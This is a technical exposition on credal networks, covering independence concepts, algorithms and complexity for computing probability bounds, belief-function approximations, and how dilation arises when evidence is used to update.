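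The epistemic extension always contains the strong extension, so its bounds are at least as wide. According to *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014), epistemic irrelevance has no sensitivity analysis interpretation in general, because its extreme points can violate the product rule. This objection depends on the assumption that the unknown exact distribution obeys the rule. If the independence may be only approximate, the additional distributions in the epistemic extension are candidates too.

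The direction of the arrows also matters more than in a Bayesian network. De Bock's example is a chain from smoking to lung cancer to a test result. Reversing both arrows in a Bayesian network would leave the independences unchanged. Under epistemic irrelevance, once we know whether the person has cancer, the original chain makes smoking irrelevant to the test, while the reversed chain makes the test irrelevant to smoking. De Bock regards this as an advantage because people who build networks usually feel that the direction of an arrow means something.

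### Which independences can be read from the graph

The Markov condition implies further independences, and in a Bayesian network we can find them with a test called d-separation. We check every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Where two arrows on a path meet head to head, the variable between them blocks the path if we know neither its value nor that of any of its descendants. Any other variable on the path blocks it if we know its value. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what we know.

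Cozman proves that d-separation implies strong independence in the strong extension if every combination of values has positive probability. This is because each extreme point of the strong extension is an ordinary Bayesian network on the same graph, so d-separation implies independence in each of them.

With epistemic independence, d-separation can fail even when the Markov condition holds. Cozman's example is a chain W → X → Y → Z, with a probability interval in every row of its tables. A group of experts agree on a set of joint distributions that respects all the intervals and satisfies the epistemic Markov condition. X blocks the only path between W and Z, so once we know that X is true, learning W should not change the probability of Z. But the lower probability of Z is about 0.374 given X alone and 0.380 given X and W.

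The experts' set is not the largest one that meets the conditions, and Cozman left open whether the largest has the same problem when irrelevance must hold in both directions. De Bock later obtained a positive result for the epistemic extension, where the graph requires irrelevance only in particular directions. The result uses a stricter, asymmetric test called AD-separation. To show that one variable is irrelevant to another, we check that every path from the first to the second is blocked. A variable with a known value blocks a path only if the path leaves it along an arrow that points away from that variable. Head-to-head variables work as before.

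In the smoking chain, the path from smoking to the test follows the arrow out of "cancer", so smoking is irrelevant to the test once we know whether the person has cancer. The reverse path leaves "cancer" against the arrow, so the test may still be relevant to smoking. In Cozman's chain, AD-separation makes W irrelevant to Z given X, so the experts' problem cannot arise in the epistemic extension.

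Cozman considered restoring d-separation by imposing a rule called contraction. Under this rule, if Y is irrelevant to X, and irrelevant to W once we know X, then Y is irrelevant to X and W together. This always holds for exact probabilities, because P(x, w) = P(x) × P(w | x). De Bock objects to treating it as an axiom for sets. A credal set for X and a credal set for W given each value of X do not determine the joint set, since the two may be tied together, as in the example of the machine with a missing record. Y could be irrelevant to each part and still be relevant to the ties between them.

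### A route from epistemic to strong independence

Cozman also objects that epistemic independence can be lost when a probability is revised. Suppose that, in the two-toss example, an expert reports that the probability of heads on the second toss is exactly 0.4. It seems natural to change that probability to 0.4 in each of the six extreme points and keep the probabilities for the first toss given the second. The point (2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/3) then becomes (0.20, 0.24, 0.20, 0.36). Heads on the first toss now raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.40 to 0.45, so the tosses are no longer epistemically independent.

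Cozman's remedy, the strong Markov condition, requires each variable to be epistemically independent of its other non-descendants given its parents, and to remain so after any changes of this kind to beliefs about the non-descendants. Cozman proves that, with convex local credal sets, this is equivalent to the Markov condition under strong independence. In the example, this is because once the second toss has a single exact probability, learning the first toss must not change it, and only distributions that obey the product rule meet that requirement.

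This argument gives strong independence a justification that doesn't assume the product rule from the start. But it depends on changing the extreme points one at a time. If we instead put the new figure of 0.4 in the table and rebuild the joint set, the problem disappears. Epistemic independence then requires the second toss to have probability 0.4 of heads whatever the first toss shows, so every distribution in the new set obeys the product rule. People who think that the probabilities linking two variables should stay fixed while beliefs about one of them change will find the argument persuasive. That view is natural if the probabilities describe a physical mechanism, but in that case the evidence already favours strong independence.

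### When the two extensions give the same bounds

Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, identify several cases in which the strong and epistemic extensions lead to identical answers:

- any single variable in a tree, where no variable has more than one parent, if there is no evidence
- the last variable in a chain, given evidence about any of the earlier ones
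- the next state of a hidden Markov model, which is a chain of unobserved states with a reading from each, given the readings so far
- any variable in a naive Bayes network, where one variable is the only parent of all the others, given evidence about those others
- any variable with parents in a network where every parentless variable is vacuous and every other table is exact, if there is no evidence

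A chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ shows why the extra freedom often makes no difference. We find the lower probability of X₃ by choosing the lowest value in each row of its table. The epistemic extension lets this choice vary with X₁, but the lowest value in a row is the same whatever X₁ is. The two tosses are different because whether they match depends on both, so in a network "match" would be a variable with two parents.

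Even in a tree, the extensions can give different answers to questions that run against the arrows. An example from Mauá and colleagues uses a hidden Markov model with two states, which we can picture as a machine's condition on Monday and Tuesday. The machine is sound on Monday with probability 3/4 and stays in the same condition overnight with probability 3/4. A gauge shows Monday's condition correctly with probability 3/4. On Tuesday an alarm rings with probability between 1/4 and 1/2 if the machine is sound, and between 1/2 and 3/4 if it is faulty. Given that the alarm rang, what is the lower probability that Monday's gauge showed "sound"?

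In the strong extension it is 4/7, or about 0.57. We get it by assuming that the alarm rings with probability 1/4 for a sound machine and 3/4 for a faulty one. In the epistemic extension, the alarm's probability can also depend on Monday's condition. We can choose the lower end of each interval if the machine was sound on Monday and the upper end if it was faulty. The alarm then rings with probability 15/64 in combination with a sound machine on Monday and 11/64 in combination with a faulty one. So the machine was sound on Monday with probability 15/26, and the gauge showed "sound" with probability

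15/26 × 3/4 + 11/26 × 1/4 = 7/13

or about 0.54.

Mauá and colleagues give a lower figure, 13/28 or about 0.46. Their calculation also lets the alarm depend on what the gauge showed, which their definition excludes. The gauge's table is exact, so once we know Monday's condition, learning about the alarm can't change the gauge's probabilities. With exact probabilities, independence works both ways, so the alarm can't depend on the gauge either. The example still proves their point that the extensions can differ in a hidden Markov model, but the gap is smaller than they report.

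The last case on the list implies that adding the extra nodes from the previous section can change the model. Suppose we give each toss of the coin a vacuous parent whose two values select a chance of heads of 0.4 or 0.5. All the other tables are now exact, so the epistemic extension also gives [0.50, 0.52] for a match. The model has changed because the new nodes add the assumption that each toss has a definite chance of heads, which doesn't depend on how the other toss lands.

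### Should the joint set be convex?

The main argument for convex sets is the betting argument from the previous section, that adding mixtures doesn't change any lower or upper expectation and so doesn't change anyone's behaviour. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* goes further and bases convex credal sets on axioms about preferences.

The objection is that mixing destroys independence even when everyone accepts it, as it did for the two experts on machine breakdowns. The betting argument can't account for this loss because nobody can bet directly on independence. A ticket pays according to what happens to the machines, so its expectation is a weighted sum of joint probabilities, whereas the product rule requires each joint probability to equal the product of the machines' individual probabilities.

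Cozman's definition of strong independence is compatible with both views because it neither requires nor forbids convexity. De Bock prefers the complete extension, which is easy to understand as a set of candidate Bayesian networks, and is puzzled that most authors choose the strong extension.

If someone believes in an unknown exact distribution with exact independences, De Bock's preference is hard to fault, because the mixtures are not candidates for that distribution and do not change the bounds. Someone who starts from betting has a reason to include the mixtures but, as Couso and colleagues admit, betting alone does not justify imposing the product rule on the extreme points. The strong extension combines the product rule from the first view with the mixtures from the second. This dispute does not arise for the epistemic extension, which is already convex because its conditions are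 linear constraints on the joint probabilities.

Couso and colleagues found one exception to the rule that convexity makes no difference. Two urns have the same contents, ten balls of which five, six, seven or eight are red and the rest white, and someone draws one ball from each. A bet pays 3 for red then white, 1 for two reds, and nothing otherwise. If r is the chance of red, the expected payment is 3r(1 − r) + r². The upper expectation is 1.12, reached at both r = 0.7 and r = 0.8. But if we take the convex hull of the four chances before multiplying, r can be 0.75, which is impossible with ten balls, and the upper expectation rises to 1.125. When the same unknown chance governs both draws, an analyst should therefore multiply first and take the convex hull afterwards.

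## Computing the bounds

The usual question for a credal network is how probable one thing is given another, such as an attack on Yugoslavia given an increase in propaganda. Under strong independence, the answer consists of the smallest and largest values of

P(query | evidence) = P(query and evidence) / P(evidence)

among the joint distributions in the strong extension, leaving out any that give the evidence probability zero.

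The strong extension usually has infinitely many members, but we only need to check its extreme points. Mauá and Cozman prove this by conditioning a mixture of distributions on the evidence. The mixture's probability for the query is then a weighted average of its components' probabilities, with the weights shifted toward components that made the evidence more probable. An average always lies within the range of the values averaged, so no mixture gives a lower or higher answer than all of its components. In a separately specified network, where the choice in one table row doesn't restrict the others, each extreme point combines one extreme point from every row, so we can find the bounds by searching a finite list of ordinary Bayesian networks.

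### A posterior worked by hand

In the network of X0 and its two children, X1 and X2, suppose we observe that both children are true and want the probability of x0. It is easiest to work with odds:

P(x0 | x1, x2) / P(not x0 | x1, x2) = P(x0) / P(not x0) × P(x1 | x0) / P(x1 | not x0) × P(x2 | x0) / P(x2 | not x0)

Each of the five table rows affects only one of the three factors on the right, so we can minimise or maximise each factor separately.

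| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of x0 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| Ratio for x1 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 |
| Ratio for x2 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 |
| Posterior odds of x0 | 0.234 | 3.43 |
| Posterior probability of x0 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The interval is [0.19, 0.77].

Corani, Antonucci and Zaffalon also consider tied tables for this network. The table for X1 has either 0.3 and 0.1 in its two rows or 0.4 and 0.2, and the table for X2 has either 0.5 and 0.7 or 0.6 and 0.8. The ratio is then 3 or 2 for x1, and 0.714 or 0.75 for x2. The posterior odds run from 0.25 × 2 × 0.714 = 0.357 to 1 × 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so the interval for the posterior probability shrinks to [0.26, 0.69].

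This tie on X1 made no difference to the probability of x1 alone, but it narrows the posterior interval because it rules out the combinations that give the bounds, in which one row is low and the other high. The tie in the section on joint distributions, where one expert proposed 0.3 with 0.2 and the other 0.4 with 0.1, has the opposite effect. It narrowed the interval for the probability of x1 but leaves this posterior interval unchanged, because it still allows the ratios 1.5 and 4.

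An algorithm has to optimise the fraction as a whole, because bounding the numerator and denominator separately can give bounds that are too wide. P(x0, x1, x2) lies in [0.03, 0.12] and P(not x0, x1, x2) lies in [0.035, 0.128]. Adding the two intervals puts the probability of the evidence in [0.065, 0.248]. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 0.12, and dividing the largest by the smallest gives 1.85, which is too large to be a probability. The error occurs because P(x0, x1, x2) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the second division sets it to 0.12 in the numerator and 0.03 in the denominator. Using the exact bounds for the denominator, [0.086, 0.20], still gives [0.15, 1.40].

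### Why listing the extreme points fails

This network was easy because we could see at once which end of each interval to use. In general, the right choice for one row depends on the choices for others. Consider two independent coin tosses again, but now let the chances of heads, a and b, lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.7]. The probability that the results match is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Raising *a* makes a match more likely if *b* is above 0.5 and less likely if *b* is below 0.5. When *a* and *b* are both 0.4, the probability of a match is 0.52. Raising only one of them to 0.7 lowers this probability to 0.46, but raising both to 0.7 gives 0.58, the upper bound. A search that changes one value at a time could therefore stop at 0.52.

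Trying every combination is safe but soon becomes impossible. The X0 network has only 32 extreme points, but if X0 had twenty children there would be 41 rows and 2⁴¹ extreme points, about 2.2 trillion. (The odds formula would still solve that case in moments if we observed all the children, so a huge number of extreme points doesn't always make a problem hard.)

Each extreme point is a Bayesian network that also takes work to evaluate, because the number of joint probabilities to add up doubles with each unobserved true-or-false variable. Algorithms for Bayesian networks reduce this work by variable elimination, which sums out a few variables at a time. To find the probability of an attack given propaganda in the Yugoslavia network, one can combine the tables for assassination, coup and regime change into a table for regime change alone, use that to get a table for the Soviet decision, and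 continue towards the attack, with no more than three variables involved in any step.

The graph's treewidth is the size of the largest group of variables in the best such scheme, minus one. It is 2 for the Yugoslavia network and 1 for a tree. If the treewidth is small, inference in a Bayesian network can be fast even with thousands of variables. In a credal network, variable elimination handles the summing, but the search over extreme points still has to be done.

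### Passing intervals along the arrows

A polytree is a graph without loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. In a Bayesian network of this shape, an algorithm by Judea Pearl computes a "message" in each direction along every arrow. The message from child to parent records how strongly the evidence on the child's side favours each value of the parent. The message from parent to child records how probable each of the parent's values is, given the evidence elsewhere. The algorithm multiplies the incoming messages at the query variable.

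The 2U algorithm, published by Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998, extends this to credal polytrees whose variables all have two values. For such variables, each message can be a single number, so its possible values form an interval. The algorithm computes the ends of each interval from the ends of the intervals before it. The calculation for x0 was a small example, with the interval [1.5, 4] as X1's message and [0.625, 0.857] as X2's. The bounds are exact, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

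When a variable has three values, a message takes two numbers to specify, so the set of possible messages is a region in a plane. The number of corners of this region can multiply at every step. Tessem's 1992 method stays fast by keeping only an interval for each value. But as with intervals on a single variable, this allows combinations that no message has, so the final bounds can be too wide.

For graphs with loops, a variant called L2U (loopy 2U) repeatedly recomputes the messages to try to make them settle. The corresponding method for Bayesian networks is often reasonably accurate, according to Mauá and Cozman, but there is no guarantee that L2U's messages will settle or that its bounds will be right. An extension called GL2U handles variables with more than two values by replacing each with a cluster of two-valued variables, also without a guarantee.

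### Exact optimisation

Other methods treat the problem as optimisation. Write a for P(x0), b and c for the probabilities of x1 given x0 and "not x0", and d and e for those of x2. The upper bound in the X0 network is the largest value of

abd / (abd + (1 − a)ce)

with a between 0.2 and 0.5, and the other unknowns within their own limits. The numerator and denominator are multilinear, which means that if we fix all the unknowns but one, each changes at a constant rate in the one that remains.

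In a large network, a formula written out like this has exponentially many terms. De Campos and Cozman avoid this by using the steps of variable elimination as constraints. Each entry in an intermediate table becomes a new unknown with its own short equation, and the program stays small if the treewidth is small. A multilinear solver usually works by branch and bound. It divides the permitted ranges into pieces, computes a limit on the best solution possible in each piece, and discards any piece that can't contain a better solution than the best one found so far. A completed run gives the exact bound, apart from rounding errors. If the run stops early, the true bound lies between the best solution found and the best limit among the remaining pieces.

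This approach accepts linear inequalities directly, so it avoids enumerating extreme points. A short list of inequalities can define a set with millions of them. However, multilinear solvers are slow and can be numerically unstable.

If the extreme points are available, the multilinear program can become an integer program, a linear problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each extreme point gets a switch that is 0 or 1, and exactly one switch per row is on. The program still contains products of a switch b and a number r between 0 and 1, but a new unknown t can replace each product if it satisfies

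0 ≤ t ≤ b and r − 1 + b ≤ t ≤ r

These inequalities force t to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal r when b is 1. The result is exact, and mature commercial and academic solvers exist for such problems, but Mauá and Cozman report that integer programming has not matched more specialised algorithms in tests.

One of those algorithms is a credal version of variable elimination. For each partial choice of extreme points, it records how much the choice contributes to the probability of the evidence with the query true and with the query false. For an upper bound, the algorithm can discard a partial choice if another contributes at least as much with the query true and no more with the query false. In the X0 network, we can combine the two rows for x1 in four ways, and the combination of 0.4 given x0 and 0.1 given "not x0" beats the other three, whatever the rest of the network contains. The number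 of remaining choices still grows exponentially in the worst case, but it usually stays manageable. In tests on a large collection of artificial networks, this algorithm outperformed integer programming.

A relaxed version also discards choices that are only slightly better than another. Its error is at most a tolerance ε that the user chooses, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε, as long as the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. In practice, it performs about the same as the exact version because the running-time bound hides large constant factors.

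### Inner and outer approximations

An approximate interval is inner if it lies inside the exact one and outer if it contains it. If a component's upper probability of failure must be below 0.01, an outer approximation of [0.002, 0.008] proves that it is, but an inner approximation with the same numbers does not, because the search may have missed a worse case. Computing both shows how far each could be from the exact interval.

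Linear programming gives an inner approximation. The algorithm starts with any permitted set of tables, fixes all but one variable's table, and finds the best values for that table, which is a linear problem that solvers handle quickly. It then does the same for the other variables in turn until nothing improves. Every set of tables it visits defines a permitted Bayesian network, so the interval can't be too wide, but it can be too narrow if the search stops before reaching the true bound. In the coin example with chances in [0.4, 0.7], a search for the upper bound that starts with both chances at 0.45 moves them to 0.4 and stops at 0.52. A search that starts with both at 0.55, the middle of the range, finds the correct bound of 0.58. Restarting from several places reduces the risk of stopping early but doesn't remove it.

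In preliminary experiments by Antonucci and colleagues, this method was more accurate than GL2U and another leading approximate method. Other inner methods, such as simulated annealing and genetic programming, add random changes to help the search escape local optima. Tessem's intervals are outer approximations. IPE, which removes arrows until it can run 2U on the remaining polytrees, can also produce outer bounds. L2U is neither an inner nor an outer method, so its answer could be wrong in either direction.

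### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. It deals mainly with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an upper probability exceeds 0.5. An algorithm that answers such questions can also find the upper probability by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ten questions narrow it to within a thousandth.

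Four classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to require a search.
- **PP** contains problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of an enormous collection of cases pass an easy test.
- **NP^PP** contains searches in which checking a single candidate may require solving PP problems.

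A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For Bayesian networks in general, deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, because computing a probability amounts to a weighted count of combinations. For credal networks under strong independence, the same decision is NP^PP-complete, because the algorithm also has to search for the best extreme point, and scoring each point requires computing a probability in a Bayesian network.

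The extra difficulty is clearest on polytrees, where inference in Bayesian networks is easy. Mauá and colleagues prove that inference in credal polytrees is hard by turning the partition problem, which is NP-complete, into a credal network. The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Their network has a chain of three-valued variables, which we can picture as three tanks, A, B and C, each starting with a third of the probability. For each number on the list there is a vacuous two-valued variable, and its value decides whether tank A or tank B leaks into C. The leaking tank keeps a share 2⁻ᵛ of its contents, where v is the number divided by half the total of the list. At the end, A and B together hold

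(2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ) / 3

where a and b are the sums of v for the two groups and always add up to 2. This expression is smallest when a and b are both 1, which leaves 2/3 in tank C. So the upper probability of C is exactly 2/3 if the list splits evenly, as 3, 2, 1 does, and lower if it doesn't. For 3, 1, 1 it is about 0.663. A fast algorithm for upper probabilities in polytrees would therefore also solve partition quickly. In a Bayesian network each two-valued variable would have exact probabilities, and a single pass along the chain would give the answer.

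The table compares Bayesian networks with the two kinds of credal network. The epistemic column covers networks that assume epistemic irrelevance, which means that learning the value of one variable leaves another's credal set unchanged.

| Graph and question | Bayesian | Strong | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, evidence on the children | P | P | P |
| Next state of a hidden Markov model | P | P | P |
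| Tree, no evidence | P | P | P |
| Tree, with evidence | P | NP-hard | P |
| Polytree, two-valued variables | P | P | open in 2014 |
| Polytree, three or more values | P | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Treewidth below a fixed limit | P | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Any graph | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

Mauá and Cozman call the networks that 2U can solve "a truly isolated island of tractability". Computing the bounds in trees under strong independence is hard even if only one variable has three values and the rest have two. If that variable also had two values, 2U could solve the problem.

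Approximating the bounds is also hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a maximum error when variables can have any number of values, even on polytrees. The tolerance guarantee for credal variable elimination is consistent with this result because it applies only when the number of values per variable is bounded.

These classifications are all theorems, but they rule out fast algorithms only if P and NP are different, which remains unproved. According to Mauá and colleagues, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed in 2010 that no algorithm for Bayesian networks can do better than exponential time in the treewidth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis, that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*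 (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither refutation itself provides a faster method for Bayesian or credal networks, but the 2010 argument no longer rules one out. The NP-completeness results never depended on the hypothesis.

### Why trees are easier under epistemic irrelevance

A weaker form of independence can make the bounds easier to compute, even though it admits more joint distributions. For example, *Recent advances in imprecise-probabilistic graphical models* (de Cooman, De Bock and Van Camp, 2012) describes an exact algorithm for trees, MePiCTIr, whose running time is roughly proportional to the number of variables.

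The algorithm replaces the fraction with the expected value of a bet. For a trial value μ, the bet pays 1 − μ if the query is true and loses μ if it is false, but is called off unless the evidence occurs. The lower probability of the query given the evidence is the largest μ for which the bet's lower expectation is at least zero.

We can test this on x0, given x1 and x2, with μ = 0.15. Start with the children. If x0 is true the bet gains money, so the worst case is the smallest probability of the evidence, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If x0 is false the bet loses money, so the worst case is the largest, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Now move up to the parent, where the worst case is P(x0) = 0.2:

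0.2 × 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.8 × 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.0063

This is positive, so μ can be higher. At μ = 0.25 the result is −0.0095, so μ is too high. The result reaches zero at μ = 0.19, the same lower bound as before. The bounds match because the strong and epistemic extensions give the same bounds for this kind of question in a naive Bayes network.

In a larger tree, the algorithm works from the leaves to the root in the same way, choosing the worst mass function in each row. These choices never conflict under epistemic irrelevance, because a row can use different mass functions in different situations. Under strong independence, a row must use the same mass function in every situation, but the worst choice in one situation may not be the worst in another. The search is hard because it must find the best compromise between situations.

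The algorithm assumes that the evidence has a positive lower probability. Its answers are exact under epistemic irrelevance. They are also outer bounds for the strong extension, so they are useful to a modeller who prefers strong independence.

### Belief functions on chains

Sangalli and colleagues look for outer bounds that are quick to compute under complete independence, which gives the same bounds as the strong extension. Their 2025 method uses belief functions from Dempster-Shafer theory, which distribute a total weight of one over sets of outcomes. A belief function doesn't specify how the weight on a set with several outcomes is divided among them.

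Suppose a machine is sound today with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A sound machine is still sound tomorrow with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and a faulty one is sound tomorrow, after a repair, with probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The exact bounds for tomorrow are

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The belief function for today puts weight 0.4 on "sound" and 0.3 on "faulty", and leaves 0.3 undecided. For the lower bound, the exact method multiplies the undecided weight by 0.3, the less favourable of the two lower probabilities. The belief-function method multiplies it by their product, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, as though the machine had to pass two tests. The resulting lower bound is 0.48, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound of 0.80.

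The loss builds up along the chain. If the same tables apply every night, the exact interval settles at [0.60, 0.83] and the belief-function interval at [0.56, 0.86], whatever the machine's condition on the first day. More generally, De Cooman and colleagues prove that the exact bounds converge to limits that don't depend on the starting point if, after some fixed number of steps, every state has a positive upper probability from every starting state.

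Sangalli and colleagues prove that their interval always contains the exact one if each single outcome gets its lower probability as its weight and the remaining weight goes to the set of all outcomes or to sets that omit just one. Other weights can match the same probability intervals but break the guarantee. In their counterexample, four outcomes each have the interval [0.2, 0.3], and the lower probabilities of some later event given each outcome are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Putting weight 0.2 on each outcome, 0.1 on the set of the first two and 0.1 on the set of the last two fits the intervals, but gives the event a lower probability of 0.54, above the exact value of 0.52.

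With three or more outcomes, the recipe may also require negative weights, which belief functions don't allow. The analyst must then widen the intervals before using the recipe. In one example, an urn holds balls of four colours, and each colour has its own biased coin. Someone draws a ball and tosses the matching coin. The exact lower probability of heads is 0.328, but widening the colour intervals in the best way lowers the computed bound to 0.27. (The paper gives 0.253, but its formula gives 0.269.) A refined method, which solves a linear program to find the best weights for each bound, gives 0.286.

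In experiments with random intervals, the method widened intervals for two-valued variables by 19 per cent on average after one step, and by about 40 per cent in the long run. For eight-valued variables, one step widened them by 60 per cent with the recipe and 32 per cent with the refined weights. When the original intervals were narrow, the recipe did much worse than the refined version because it needed widening more often.

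The basic method takes little computation. For k variables with n values each, it needs on the order of kn³ operations, whereas keeping the full belief function for the chain would require exponentially many sets. But exact bounds for these chains are also easy to compute, which is why the researchers could measure the loss. The method would be valuable only if its bounds stayed reasonably tight on graphs where exact bounds are infeasible to compute, and this hasn't been tested. The researchers conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be practical, except with two-valued variables or the refined weights.

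### What software computes

Most analysts will use the algorithms their software offers. One option is pyAgrum, a Python library for graphical models. According to its reference page, *Credal Network*, a user can build a network from two Bayesian networks, one with the lower probabilities and one with the upper. The library then converts the intervals into extreme points. It can also start from a table of counts and apply the imprecise Dirichlet model, but the default weight, s = 0, produces exact frequencies and therefore a Bayesian network unless the user changes it.

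pyAgrum offers two ways to compute bounds, Monte Carlo sampling and loopy propagation, and gives no error guarantee for either. Loopy propagation is L2U, which needs two-valued variables. The library can convert other variables to two-valued ones, but the documentation warns that this may make the results extremely imprecise and recommends sampling instead. On a polytree with two-valued variables there are no loops, so L2U reduces to 2U and should give exact bounds.

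Sampling tries many permitted Bayesian networks and keeps the lowest and highest answers, so it gives an inner approximation. Users can limit the running time or the number of iterations, or stop when the results barely change, though those results may still be far from the true bounds. If X0 had twenty children and we observed all of them, only one of the 2.2 trillion extreme points would give the upper bound, and a million random draws would have about one chance in two million of finding it. For a network of that shape, the odds formula gives the exact bound with 41 simple choices, so checking whether a problem has an easy structure is worthwhile before relying on a general-purpose routine.

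## How the bounds change when evidence arrives

When evidence E arrives, we update the probability of an event A in each member of a credal set by Bayes' rule, the formula for P(query | evidence) in the previous section, and take the smallest and largest results as the new bounds. Surprisingly, some observations widen an interval whatever their outcome, and an interval that starts at [0, 1] may never narrow.

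### Evidence that some members call impossible

Bayes' rule divides by P(E), so it can't update a distribution in the credal set that gives the evidence E probability zero. If every distribution in the set does so, the updated interval is vacuous, running from 0 to 1. The case is harder when only some of them do, which makes the lower probability of E zero and the upper probability positive.

De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two conventions for updating on evidence whose lower probability is zero. *Natural extension* makes the updated interval vacuous, meaning it runs from 0 to 1. *Regular extension* drops the distributions in the set that give the evidence probability zero and updates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls regular extension the standard assumption.

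Suppose the probability of a disease lies in [0, 0.2], and a test detects 90 per cent of cases and never gives a false positive. The probability of a positive result then lies in [0, 0.18]. After a positive result, every distribution in the set that gave the disease a nonzero probability now gives it probability 1, so regular extension gives 1. Natural extension gives [0, 1], because the set also includes a distribution in which the disease, and therefore a positive result, has probability zero.

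Natural extension is the most cautious update consistent with the bets a person accepted beforehand. But if the credal set encloses an unknown exact distribution, a member that gives the evidence probability zero can't be that distribution, so it is reasonable to drop it, as regular extension does. The imprecise Dirichlet model also needs regular extension. Before any marbles are drawn from a bag, the lower probability of red is zero, so under natural extension the first red marble would make every interval vacuous, and the intervals would stay vacuous after any later sample. The rest of this section uses regular extension.

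### The three prisoners

One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, each with probability 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will live. If B is to be executed, the guard has to name C, and if C is to be executed, the guard has to name B. If A is to be executed, the guard can name either.

Let λ be the probability that the guard names B when free to choose. The guard names B with probability 1/3 × λ when A is to be executed, and with probability 1/3 when C is. So after hearing "B will live", A's probability of execution is

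(λ/3) / (λ/3 + 1/3) = λ / (1 + λ)

If the guard names C, it is (1 − λ) / (2 − λ).

| Guard's habit | A's probability after "B will live" | A's probability after "C will live" |
|---|---|---|
| Never names B when free to choose (λ = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Picks at random (λ = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always names B when free to choose (λ = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

If A knows nothing about the guard's habits, λ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the interval is [0, 1/2] after either answer. A starts with an exact probability of 1/3 and knows in advance that it will widen to [0, 1/2]. This is an example of dilation, in which an event's probability interval widens whatever the observation turns out to be.

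De Cooman and Zaffalon tell the story with one prisoner going free, and note that it is nearly the same as the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that does not hide the car. The usual advice is to switch to the remaining door, which hides the car with probability 2/3 if a host with a choice of doors picks at random. If nothing is known about how the host chooses, the probability is [1/2, 1], so switching is never worse than staying but may be no better. A contestant who decides to switch before any door opens still wins with probability exactly 2/3, so opening a door dilates this probability too. If the host could also have declined to open a door, the interval for the remaining door widens to [0, 1].

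### When an observation causes dilation

In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to dilation. One of their conditions guarantees dilation, meaning that the lower bound on A's probability falls and the upper bound rises whatever the result. The condition is that, for every possible result, some member that gives A its lowest probability gives A a lower probability after that result, and some member that gives A its highest probability gives A a higher one.

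For both bounds to move outwards, a convex credal set must also contain, for every possible result, a member that makes A and that result independent. This is because the result lowers the probability of A under the member that gives the new lower bound and raises it under the member that gives the new upper bound. If we move gradually from one member to the other through their mixtures, we must pass a point where the result does neither. With the prisoners, this happens when λ is 1/2. Evidence therefore cannot cause dilation if it raises the probability of A under every member or lowers it under every member.

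The urns used earlier to explain epistemic irrelevance are another example, because seeing the second ball widens the interval for the first whether the second is red or white.

In a separately specified network, if a true-or-false parent has a single true-or-false child, observing the child dilates the parent exactly when the intervals in the child's two rows overlap at more than an endpoint. Suppose a patient is ill with probability 0.5, and a new test has been positive for three of four ill people and two of four healthy ones. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet model puts the chance of a positive result in [0.50, 0.83] for the ill and [0.33, 0.67] for the healthy. These intervals overlap, so a positive result could even be more likely for healthy people than for ill ones. The probability of illness widens from 0.5 to [0.43, 0.71] after a positive result and to [0.20, 0.60] after a negative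 one.

With ten times as many people and the same proportions, the rows are [0.71, 0.76] and [0.48, 0.52], and the dilation disappears. A positive result gives [0.58, 0.62] and a negative one [0.31, 0.38]. However, *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain robust Bayesian models dilation appears even as the sample grows without limit.

### Rules that avoid dilation

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) uses the term contraction for the opposite effect, in which every possible result narrows the interval. It argues that contraction should unsettle people just as much, because it is as if "some knowledge is created out of thin air". If every result would exclude the same values, it is hard to see why the person included them beforehand.

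*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves that conditioning member by member can't cause contraction when the observation has finitely many possible results. For the member that gives A its lowest probability, the updated probabilities of A, weighted by how likely that member makes each result, average to that same lowest probability. At least one result must therefore leave this member's probability of A no higher than before, so the lower bound can't rise for every result.

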